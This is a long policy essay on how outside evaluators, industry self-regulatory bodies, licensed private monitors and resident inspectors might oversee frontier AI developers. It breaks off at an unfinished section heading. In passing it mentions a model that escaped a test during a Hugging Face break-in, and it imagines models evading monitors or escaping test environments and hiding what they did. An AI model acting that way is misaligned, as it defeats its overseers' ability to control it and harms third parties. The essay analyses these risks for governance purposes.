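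But the value of a precise question depends on who chose it. Employees often tell an investigator about problems that nobody had thought to ask about, and an evaluator who may speak only to approved staff will hear about fewer of them. The critics are right that this is not what Altman promised. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) largely agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he is glad the agreements exist and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

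Anthropic gives METR broader access but has also redacted heavily. The redactions in METR's November report limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration it had found. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

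His argument is reasonable, and the worry about leaks is legitimate. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, the public must take the redacted part on trust. Someone with a legal right to read the full text could check it without publishing it, but these agreements do not appear to provide for such a reader.

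### Who pays, and how many people come

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore end METR's access to that developer's models but would not reduce its income.

Accenture is in a very different position, because Anthropic funds its work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

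Anthropic seems to agree in principle that evaluators should be independent. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. According to Clubic, they should not depend on it financially or operationally either. The people who run Anthropic's joint business with Accenture have an obvious reason to want the evaluation to go smoothly, even if Accenture is too large to depend on any single client, as Anthropic might argue. Anthropic acknowledges that standards for funding, access and reporting are still unsettled, and it is discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money.

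Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That suggests it has some independence, though he also thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

The security specialist Jacob Krell thinks METR's team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the company's documents, and he points out that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners. Another contributor to the article, John Strand, called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

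METR and Redwood's three investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days at OpenAI and had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A larger team or more time would help, and allowing more time would be a small burden on the developer.

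### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. He denied ever sharing OpenAI's intellectual property. In a letter they published on 8 October, the three fired researchers said they feared the firings had frightened their former colleagues and urged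 OpenAI to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

OpenAI responded the next day. It said a thorough investigation had found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. In the statement, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also said it was still committed to embedded assessors and was finalizing their contracts.

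OpenAI did not say what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. Korbak feared that the company would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. He responded that the narrow terms showed OpenAI was quietly retreating from Altman's promise.

Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, its remaining staff have reason to be careful about reporting problems to outside evaluators such as Apollo. Two of their colleagues lost their jobs after, by those colleagues' own accounts, the company objected to their contacts with outside groups. Any developer that invites evaluators in should therefore write down what its employees may tell them and protect employees who follow those rules. Written rules would also let the company show exactly which one an employee had broken. METR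 has proposed that evaluators should be able to interview staff privately, which would help employees who are nervous about being seen to talk.

### How much of this is monitoring

Outside evaluators invited in by the companies do rather little monitoring of deployments. Four of them are doing one-off assessments. Transluce has six weeks, Apollo has four months, SecureBio is reviewing a chapter, and METR's first assignment at OpenAI covers one training run.

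Goodfire will monitor training runs, but mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. METR's work on monitoring systems is closer to planted tests, but the developer still does the daily monitoring.

METR's team at Anthropic comes closest to outside monitoring, provided it stays. It can follow a model through training and internal use, and can return to a problem a month later. But it cannot see customer data, so it cannot observe how the public uses Claude. None of these agreements provides for outside monitoring of ordinary customers' conversations and agent sessions, where much of the misuse would occur.

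The Accord only partly settles whom the evaluators answer to. It names the board committee, which could ask them what they missed. The directors on that committee may be independent of management, but they still serve the company, and a committee content with a lenient auditor would have little reason to complain. METR also has to consider its donors and reputation, and other researchers can criticize what it publishes, but none of these can make it explain a failure.

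If METR found that a model in internal use at Anthropic had tried to evade its monitors, METR could tell the company and then, after any redactions, the public. A regulator might first hear of the incident from the published report, unless the law required Anthropic to disclose it.

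## A single industry body under a public supervisor

Anthropic and OpenAI can dismiss the evaluators they invited in, and no reported term requires those evaluators to tell a regulator what they find. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) that every frontier developer had to join could fix both problems, as FINRA does for brokers. In 2026, a law graduate, the US Treasury secretary and several developers proposed versions for AI, but nobody had built one by early December.

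### Five designs

On 30 July, Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, detailed his April proposal in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). His plan would bind every company with a model that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, a level only a handful of models had reached. Staff of the self-regulatory organization (SRO) would test models before use, including those meant only for the developer's own employees. They would also audit how the developer chose its data, trained the model and monitored it after release.

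Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposes a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest to the FARO that it had followed its own published safety framework. Once a year, an audit firm would check whether the developer had followed the framework and send the FARO a confidential report. The audits would cover the models themselves only after the FARO had adopted technical standards.

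In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that concentrates on testing. Under his proposal, developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the US market. The industry body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that companies could not train their models to pass. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

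Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. It was unclear what the body would test, who would pay for it and what the SEC would do, according to the report, which Claims Journal carried as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

The fifth design has no public supervisor. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body inspired by Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The body's working name is the Standards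 Authority for Frontier AI. According to a Chinese news report, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors.

| | Supervised SRO | FARO | Standards body | Treasury plan | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent and others | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
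| Members | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; foreign ones obey the rules but have no vote | Frontier developers, at first those above 10²⁶ operations | Developers whose models reach benchmarks the body sets | Not reported | Undecided, but probably not Meta at first |
| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes, for anyone with a frontier model | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release | Not reported | No legal duty |
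| Funding | Levy on compute providers | Industry | Mostly industry | Not reported | Not reported |
| Board | Independent majority, with elected industry seats | Independent and industry members | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported | Not reported |
| Supervisor | New agency built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but unnamed | SEC | None |
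| After release | Audits of the developer's monitoring | Annual audit of procedures | Joint work on critical vulnerabilities | Not reported | Rules for reporting incidents |

No law had created any of these bodies by early December, and no reliable report of the Standards Authority's launch had appeared. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, which may or may not have been Bessent's plan. It stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

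El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. However, MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force he announced on 4 October has 120 days, until about the start of February, to recommend how to oversee the technology. The task force's head, former SEC chairman Jay Clayton, has pointed to finance as a field where regulators and companies worked out risk models together. A supervised industry body is therefore unlikely soon, but still possible.

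### Tests before release, and little afterwards

FINRA looks for misconduct in trading that has already taken place. The AI designs mostly focus on deciding whether a model is fit for release, which is more like licensing a medicine. They share much of FINRA's legal form (a private body, industry money and, in four of the five, a public supervisor) but include very little of its daily surveillance.

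Suppose a model passes its tests in March, and in May some users find a way to make it help with network intrusions. The next audit under Google's plan might be ten months away. The auditors would use a predefined set of documents, such as model cards (developers' published summaries of their models), to check whether the company had followed its procedures, and it may well have done so. Hassabis's body would work with the developer on the flaw, but only after somebody found it. The Standards Authority would presumably receive an incident report if the developer noticed the problem and followed the rules.

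Thomas's SRO would do better, because its staff could examine why the developer's monitoring had missed the intrusions and order stricter monitoring, and the supervisor could suspend the model. But the developer would still do the monitoring while the SRO checked its quality, and nobody outside the company would see the alerts from day to day.

The proposal is also weak on changes after release. A developer would attest to the FARO only for a "materially new" model, and unless the FARO defined that phrase, the developer would decide which updates counted. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that certification at a single point in time fails for systems that change between measurements. They also think there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Both points count against relying on a test before release, even if a good body runs it.

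Early testing doesn't remove the need for monitoring, but there are strong arguments for emphasizing it. A developer cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, and even one successful use of a biological weapon would be unacceptable. Testing before release also doesn't intrude on anyone's private conversations.

The omission also wastes what a single body could do best, which is to collect short alerts from every developer and look for misuse that spans several of them. Thomas's design could do this with a few small additions: a rule requiring members to send alerts, a right to run planted tests, and staff to read the results. Google's design would need much more, because its auditors come once a year and see only agreed documents.

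The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, includes continued monitoring after release in its sketch of what a FINRA for AI might do, but argues against creating one.

### The case for an industry body

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than Congress lets a civil servant earn. A hundred of them would cost an SRO $100 million a year, less than a tenth of FINRA's 2026 operating budget. Google adds that the staff could hold security clearances and so work with classified information about cyber or biological threats.

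The funding could also be steady, because Congress would not have to approve it each year. Thomas would charge the companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits in the statute, and let them pass the cost on to their customers. A levy of 0.1 percent would raise $100 million from every $100 billion spent on compute, enough to pay for the hundred engineers but not for their computers.

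The need for a supervisor's approval weakens the argument that an industry body would act faster than an agency. People who build models can probably draft a sensible rule faster than an agency can, but the SEC's review of a FINRA rule, for example, can take 240 days. An AI body would save the most time by getting a general rule approved and then updating the tests under it, as Hassabis's quarterly revisions would require. This works only if the supervisor doesn't insist on approving every new test.

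Thomas also argues that a private board may now be more independent of politics than any public commission, because after the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He would let only the board remove its members.

Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency the same advantages, with high pay, industry funding and freedom from the usual rulemaking timetable, but he argues that Congress has repeatedly given them to SROs and never to a direct regulator. That is a reasonable prediction about politics. However, his supervising agency would still need engineers as good as the SRO's to approve the rules, hear appeals and decide which companies have to join. It would have to hire them on the government salaries that were the reason for having an SRO.

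### Capture when there are only a few members

An AI industry body might have fewer than ten members, all of them rich, and several would employ the only people who fully understood the systems being overseen.

Thomas's main safeguard is a board with two or three more independent governors than industry governors. Google's plan specifies only "a combination" of the two. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, calls for a public-interest majority instead, and he is right that a combination guarantees very little if the plan doesn't say how many of each there will be.

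An independent majority on the board isn't enough if the industry chooses its members. Under Thomas's scheme, each new independent governor needs the support of most of the industry governors as well as most of the sitting independents. He sensibly wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule also gives the industry a veto. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, three industry governors could block anyone with a record of criticizing developers. The supervisor can reject a candidate it thinks is too friendly to the industry, but it can't appoint one the industry has blocked. Letting the supervisor fill any seat that stays empty for, say, 90 days would fix most of this problem.

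The Council on Foreign Relations experts raise a slower danger they call "composition drift". A board's members may start out independent, but their outside interests can change until the majority no longer puts the public first. Thomas's governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and nobody outside the board could remove them. This would protect them from an angry president but also make drift harder to reverse.

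He would have members elect the industry governors rather than give each company a seat, because a governor who needs several companies' votes has less reason to push a rule that suits only one. This probably works with thousands of voters, but if six companies elected four governors one seat at a time by majority vote, any four companies that cooperated could fill every seat. FINRA reserves seats for small firms, and an AI body could do the same for its smallest members.

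Thomas expects rivalry to help as well, since each developer wants its competitors scrutinized. Rivalry probably does help with rules that hurt one company more than another, but it would help less with continuous monitoring, which would cost every member money and could embarrass any of them. The Nasdaq dealers also competed, yet they kept a convention that suited them all. The supervisor therefore needs power to act against members directly, which Thomas's design provides.

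The levy on compute providers is one of the proposal's better answers. Developers could not threaten to withhold their fees, and the levy would also raise money from the use of foreign and open-weight models on American machines. It doesn't entirely separate the body from the companies it oversees, because Google, for example, both sells computing power and builds frontier models. The statutory minimum for funding matters more than who pays, since it stops anyone from cutting the body's budget below that level after an unwelcome finding.

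The Council on Foreign Relations experts would go further. They compare developers paying their own evaluators to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, whose fees came from the companies they rated. They think no AI company's money should fund decisions about what "safe" means, although the industry could fund shared testing equipment. This arrangement better avoids conflicts of interest, but it needs another source of funding, and an annual vote in Congress would bring back the instability that the levy avoids.

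None of this deals with staff who hope to work for a developer next. Gondwe wants limits on movement between the regulator and the companies, while Thomas wants companies to lend employees to the committees that draft the rules. There are so few experts that a strict ban would probably leave the body short of them. One compromise would let borrowed staff advise on rules but bar them from audits and investigations.

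Thomas also suggests that each developer appoint safety officers, who might need a license from the SRO and would sit on a joint committee with direct access to the SRO's board. The dismissals at OpenAI, which came after his July proposal, make this idea look more valuable. Safety staff would have an outside body they were clearly entitled to talk to, though a license would not stop their employer from firing them.

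### Who decides which companies count

A low threshold for membership burdens start-ups with costs that Google would hardly notice, while a high one excludes them from writing the rules. Established companies therefore have an interest in where the threshold is set, but Hassabis would let the standards body set it. Google would start at 10²⁶ operations and have either the FARO or NIST replace that figure with a test of what models can do.

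Thomas gives the decision to the supervisor, which could also designate companies that had structured themselves to stay below the threshold. This addresses the conflict of interest well, provided the supervisor has the expertise to judge for itself. Computing power is still not a good measure. Google considers it both too broad and too narrow a guide to risk, and it doesn't reflect how many people use a model or what they do with it.

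In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the rival Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The industry body would need an exemption from antitrust law, since competitors would be agreeing on when to release their products. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. Ferguson now sits on Clayton's task force, so his doubts may influence its recommendations.

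### Taking the place of public law

Google thinks the federal government should lead on AI issues that matter to national security, although it has supported some state laws. The FARO would ask for safety frameworks much like those California already requires, but its audit reports would be confidential. If Congress made the FARO's rules exclusive, California could no longer enforce its own requirements, and the public might learn less.

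The designs do not adequately address this. Congress could remedy it by treating the body's rules as a minimum and leaving state reporting duties in place. Gondwe's proposal to publish audit summaries, with narrow exceptions for security and trade secrets, would also help.

An industry body can weaken public law by making legislation look unnecessary, even without a statutory clause to that effect. Steele would confine an SRO to a narrow role partly for this reason, and events since September support him. The administration asked the companies to agree among themselves first, and Trump has presented the White House Accord as the industry regulating itself.

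The FARO would also have a narrow remit, covering cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but leaving chatbots and other everyday uses to existing law. Gondwe objects that many harms build up through small decisions at several companies, with no single violation for a court to find. The Council on Foreign Relations experts doubt that the public would trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear. A narrow remit limits a monitor's intrusion into private conversations, but lawmakers should not assume that anyone is monitoring for the harms it excludes.

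### One body or several

The Cato Institute objects that a FINRA for AI would do too much. The same organization might write standards, inspect developers, judge disputes and block a release worth billions of dollars. Such power would lead to ever closer federal supervision, as it did in securities, and the body would end up with the delays it was meant to avoid. Constitutional doubts about private regulators also add to the pressure for closer supervision.

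Cato would instead charter several specialized bodies under existing agencies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models counted as frontier and set a minimum standard for testing them. Public agencies could impose penalties or stop a deployment, but the specialized bodies could do so only if an agency promptly reviewed their decisions.

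The warning about concentrated power is fair, and each agency would know its own field, but the plan suits testing better than monitoring. If an agent escapes its test environment, breaks into another company's servers and hides what it did, the case involves both security and control of the model, and no existing agency is clearly responsible for control. Several monitors would also each need access to the same alerts, which would create more copies of sensitive records and make it easier for each monitor to assume that another is handling a case.

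Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations expect that a single body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The body could reduce this risk by examining models on the developers' premises and collecting only brief alerts.

### Without a supervisor

The Standards Authority would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. No law would oblige Meta to join, or stop a member from leaving after a bad report. The body could ask for records but could not legally compel members to provide them, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the reports do not set out its enforcement powers. A small developer that failed its tests would have no public agency to appeal to, and might reasonably suspect that its competitors had written the tests to suit themselves. If the authority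 ignored a serious violation, no public agency would be responsible for correcting that failure.

The choice of people could add to the difficulty. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was among the candidates under discussion for scientific adviser, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. The authority would certify evaluators, and METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes would have to stay out of any decision about METR. Under this design, the three companies would be left to enforce that rule.

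The authority could still make developers easier to compare by setting a common format for incident reports, and its certificates would help boards tell a competent auditor from a lenient one. But certification may come too late for the first round. The CNA report gives the signatories of the Accord until 31 December to hire their auditors, so they will probably choose them before any auditor is certified.

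Thomas proposes a stopgap that would keep some public control without waiting for Congress. The president could use the Defense Production Act, which allows voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, to sponsor an early version of the SRO and shield it from antitrust claims. The SRO would submit its testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that followed them. A developer with few government customers could still ignore the guidelines. They would also have to cover monitoring as well as testing, or the stopgap would leave the same gap in oversight after release as most of the permanent designs.

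## Licensed private monitors and resident public inspectors

A single industry body is hard to replace if it performs badly. A government could instead license several private monitors and require developers to hire one, or station its own inspectors inside the companies.

### A market in regulation

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest account of the licensing idea. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate. They argue that legislatures are too slow to turn broad aims into technical requirements, and that when governments leave that job to standards bodies, industry engineers end up settling questions of value, such as what counts as discrimination by an algorithm.

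Their solution is for government to set the results it wants and for private regulators to compete to find ways of achieving them. Developers would have to buy this service, as drivers have to buy insurance. The scheme differs from self-regulation because government controls the goals, a point Clark and Hadfield stressed in the first version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Clark was at OpenAI when he co-wrote it.

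Their main example for frontier AI is the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government first announces when it will license companies that do red teaming, which means attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave. It sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed company. A panel of experts then judges the applicants against a general principle. An applicant's methods must justify high confidence that the best available attacks could not make the model useful to terrorists seeking a biological toxin. The panel decides what "high confidence" means and adds more specific requirements or numerical measures over time.

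Developers compare the licensed companies on cost and efficiency, and can switch. In theory the companies do not compete on safety, because each has to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. The government checks this by measuring results among each company's clients. It could compare accident rates for self-driving cars, for example. It could also attack the clients' systems itself to see whether the licensed company had missed anything. The government could suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a company that failed to meet the standard.

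The licensing model could cover monitoring as well as testing. Hadfield and Clark imagine one private regulator that receives data from self-driving cars and looks for behaviour likely to cause accidents, and another that automatically samples a bank's transactions. A licensed AI monitor could similarly receive a developer's misuse alerts daily.

Licensing could also work across borders. Several countries could license the same monitor while setting different goals, so a developer might satisfy all of them with one contract. A country that distrusted a monitor's methods could refuse it a licence without negotiating a treaty.

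### Certification as a legal shield

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private bodies that publish safety and security standards. A developer that chose to join would get a certificate if it met one body's standards, and that body would audit it once a year. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's model could not sue the developer for damages.

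The developer would lose this protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew its certificate. The commission would re-license the private bodies periodically and could close one for ignoring violations, for example. The private bodies would have more freedom than in Hadfield and Clark's scheme because they would write the standards themselves.

Ball argues that courts are a poor place to make rules for a technology with so many uses. The first standards might come from a judge and jury with no expertise, in whichever case reached trial first. He points out that fraud victims cannot sue the phone company whose network the fraudster used. His proposed liability shield would not cover a developer whose own model escaped from a test and harmed people, so it would not have protected OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in.

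The comparison with phone companies is only partly convincing. Unlike phone companies, which do not listen to calls for signs of fraud, frontier developers already scan requests for misuse and can refuse them. Under the shield, if a developer carelessly switched off a filter and a criminal took advantage, the victim could sue only the criminal, unless the carelessness amounted to gross negligence. The shield would also make a certificate very valuable, so developers would be more tempted to look for a lenient certifier.

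### What California enacted

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on private AI assessors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Fathom, a non-profit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, had backed SB 813.

The early versions resembled his plan. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators removed this presumption and a later plan for a state AI safety commission.

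California's law as enacted, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs) by 1 January 2028. IVOs need only show expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing ways to measure them. The law sets no maximum level of risk for developers, whereas in a regulatory market the government would set the outcomes that IVOs check developers against.

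Developers do not have to hire an IVO. A developer that does may pay it reasonable market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The developer therefore cannot offer a bonus for a good report, but it can hire a different IVO after a bad one. An audit can help a developer in a lawsuit over harm, though it is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The agency must write procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO. These procedures must take account of conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity and doubts about the IVO's competence. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its funding and any changes in how it is run. It does not have to report its findings about individual developers, so legislators may not learn from the reports whether a particular model is dangerous.

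AB 1405 regulates a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law unless they have registered with the same agency. The law does not itself require any company to have an audit. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text, under which auditors:

- may not have a financial or other interest that would impair their independence, apart from a reasonable fee
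- may not audit systems or controls that they helped to build
- may not assign anyone who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company in the previous 12 months
- must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had
- must keep the records behind their findings for at least 10 years

The auditor gives its report to the company it examined, and the law does not require anyone to send a copy to the state. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency can investigate the auditor and remove it from the register. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence and reporting instead.

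Legislators also weakened a rule about auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there while they are working on the audit, so they can start negotiating the day after it ends.

*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework" and the first law of its kind in the country, though Connecticut's law arguably came earlier. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law and AI, says Connecticut passed a law in the spring that lets a state department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot. The essay also says that SB 813 failed, but the bill became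 law without its legal shield.

California has therefore created a way to recognise assessors but not a regulatory market, which would need the government to set goals and require developers to buy assessors' services. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards requiring audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, goes further. AI Frontiers reports that it would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs, which would report to federal overseers.

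### Whether developers would choose the most lenient monitor

The main objection to all these schemes is that the developer usually picks and pays the organization that judges it. Suppose there are two licensed monitors, Alder and Birch, and that Alder charges more and makes developers fix more problems.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | $12 million | $8 million |
| Cost of the changes it requires each year | $40 million | $5 million |
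| Total cost to the developer | $52 million | $13 million |
| Chance of a disaster in a year | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| Average yearly harm, if a disaster costs $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million |

By choosing Birch, the developer saves $39 million a year and adds $100 million to the average yearly harm. If it expects to pay for a tenth of any disaster, it would pay only $10 million of that extra harm, so Birch is still much cheaper. It would prefer Alder only if it expected to pay for more than 39 percent of the damage. A legal shield like Ball's would reduce its share to zero in many cases of misuse. Alder would lose clients until it relaxed its standards or closed.

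Hadfield and Clark would reply that Birch should lose its licence for failing to meet the government's standard. That works well only when failures are common enough to count, and these disasters are too rare. If five developers all used the same monitor for five years, the chance of no disaster would be 60 percent with Birch and 78 percent with Alder. Either monitor would most likely have a clean record, and the harm might already have happened by the time the government could tell them apart.

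The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. Hadfield and Clark accept that a market with two or three developers might not support competing regulators, and their example of a workable market has perhaps five or ten regulators for 1,000 companies. With six developers and three monitors, each monitor might have two clients and could lose half its income by annoying one. The government would also hesitate to revoke the licence of a monitor responsible for a third of the frontier developers. Limits on market share would keep one monitor from dominating but would not increase the number of clients.

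This worry has proved realistic in European medical device regulation, where manufacturers choose and pay a private certifier from an approved list. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone for years while certified by the German firm TÜV Rheinland, until French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP had deceived TÜV Rheinland, which was not necessarily lenient but had little commercial reason to search the factory unannounced. Europe later required unannounced visits and tightened its supervision of certifiers.

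### Assignment, better tests and insurance

The simplest remedy is for the regulator to assign monitors to developers and pay them from a common fund that developers contribute to, so that a monitor that reports bad news keeps its income. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a similar arrangement with factories in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned pollution auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements checked. These auditors were far less likely than ordinary ones to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

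This is good evidence for assignment, although the checks probably also contributed. Such checks are harder for AI because there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, whereas an auditor can repeat a smoke measurement. Assignment also weakens the competition that Hadfield and Clark want, since a monitor that cannot win clients has less reason to invest in better methods. The agency could give more work to monitors that found more real problems, but it would need enough expertise to tell which problems were real.

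Outcome audits would work better if they measured something more frequent than disasters. The agency could plant the same test attacks on every monitor's clients. If Alder's clients caught 950 of 1,000 attacks and Birch's caught 800, the agency could act without waiting for a disaster. But monitors would learn to prepare for the tests. For catastrophic risks, a government can realistically measure how well safeguards withstand known attacks, but not how unlikely a disaster is.

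AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer loses its own money if it wrongly approves a developer, while an IVO may lose some of its reputation. In the example, if an insurer covered all the damage and could tell the two monitors apart, it would expect to pay out $100 million less a year on a developer that followed Alder's standards. It could cut the premium by that amount, which would make Alder the cheaper choice by $61 million.

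But the result depends on how much the insurance covers. With a limit of $1 billion, the insurer's expected saving from Alder is only $10 million, and Birch is the cheaper choice again. The limit would have to exceed $3.9 billion for Alder to be cheaper. A pandemic started with a model's help could cost far more than any insurer could pay. Insurers may also misprice rare events, because they can collect premiums for years before they discover their mistake. AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage investments so cheaply that the US government had to rescue it in 2008.

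Insurers may also refuse to offer cover. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability left American vaccine makers, day care providers and others struggling to get insurance in the 1980s. His legal shield would also conflict with mandatory insurance, because a developer that nobody can sue over misuse has little reason to insure against it.

Insurance would probably work best for losses that are large but not ruinous, such as a series of thefts by an AI agent. American nuclear operators must carry private insurance and contribute to a shared pool that would pay about $16 billion after an accident, and the law limits their liability beyond that. The government also puts its own inspectors inside the plants rather than relying on insurers to keep them safe.

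### Inspectors who work on site

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and has usually had at least two at each site. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch maintenance and look through the plant's list of known faults. Specialists visit for larger inspections. The plant must give the inspectors an office and the same immediate access as its regular employees. Its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

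An inspector who finds a fault usually raises it with the plant before reporting it to the NRC's regional office. The inspector cannot fine the company, but the NRC can fine it or order the reactor to shut down. This separates daily observation from punishment but keeps both within one public agency.

Large banks have bigger teams of examiners. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 at JPMorgan Chase. Examiners read internal reports, question managers and test how the bank measures its risks. They can demand corrections in writing, and if the bank does not comply, the agency can issue a formal order, impose fines or remove executives. Most of this stays confidential, which encourages banks to be frank but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the examiners.

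Inspectors who work on site can still miss problems. JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on trades made by a London office. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports to the OCC, and that the examiners had not followed up on signs that the office was repeatedly breaking its own risk limits.

Having resident inspectors also does not guarantee that the agency will act. In 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected that the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio might have dangerous cracks and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the company's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay.

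### Inspectors at an AI company

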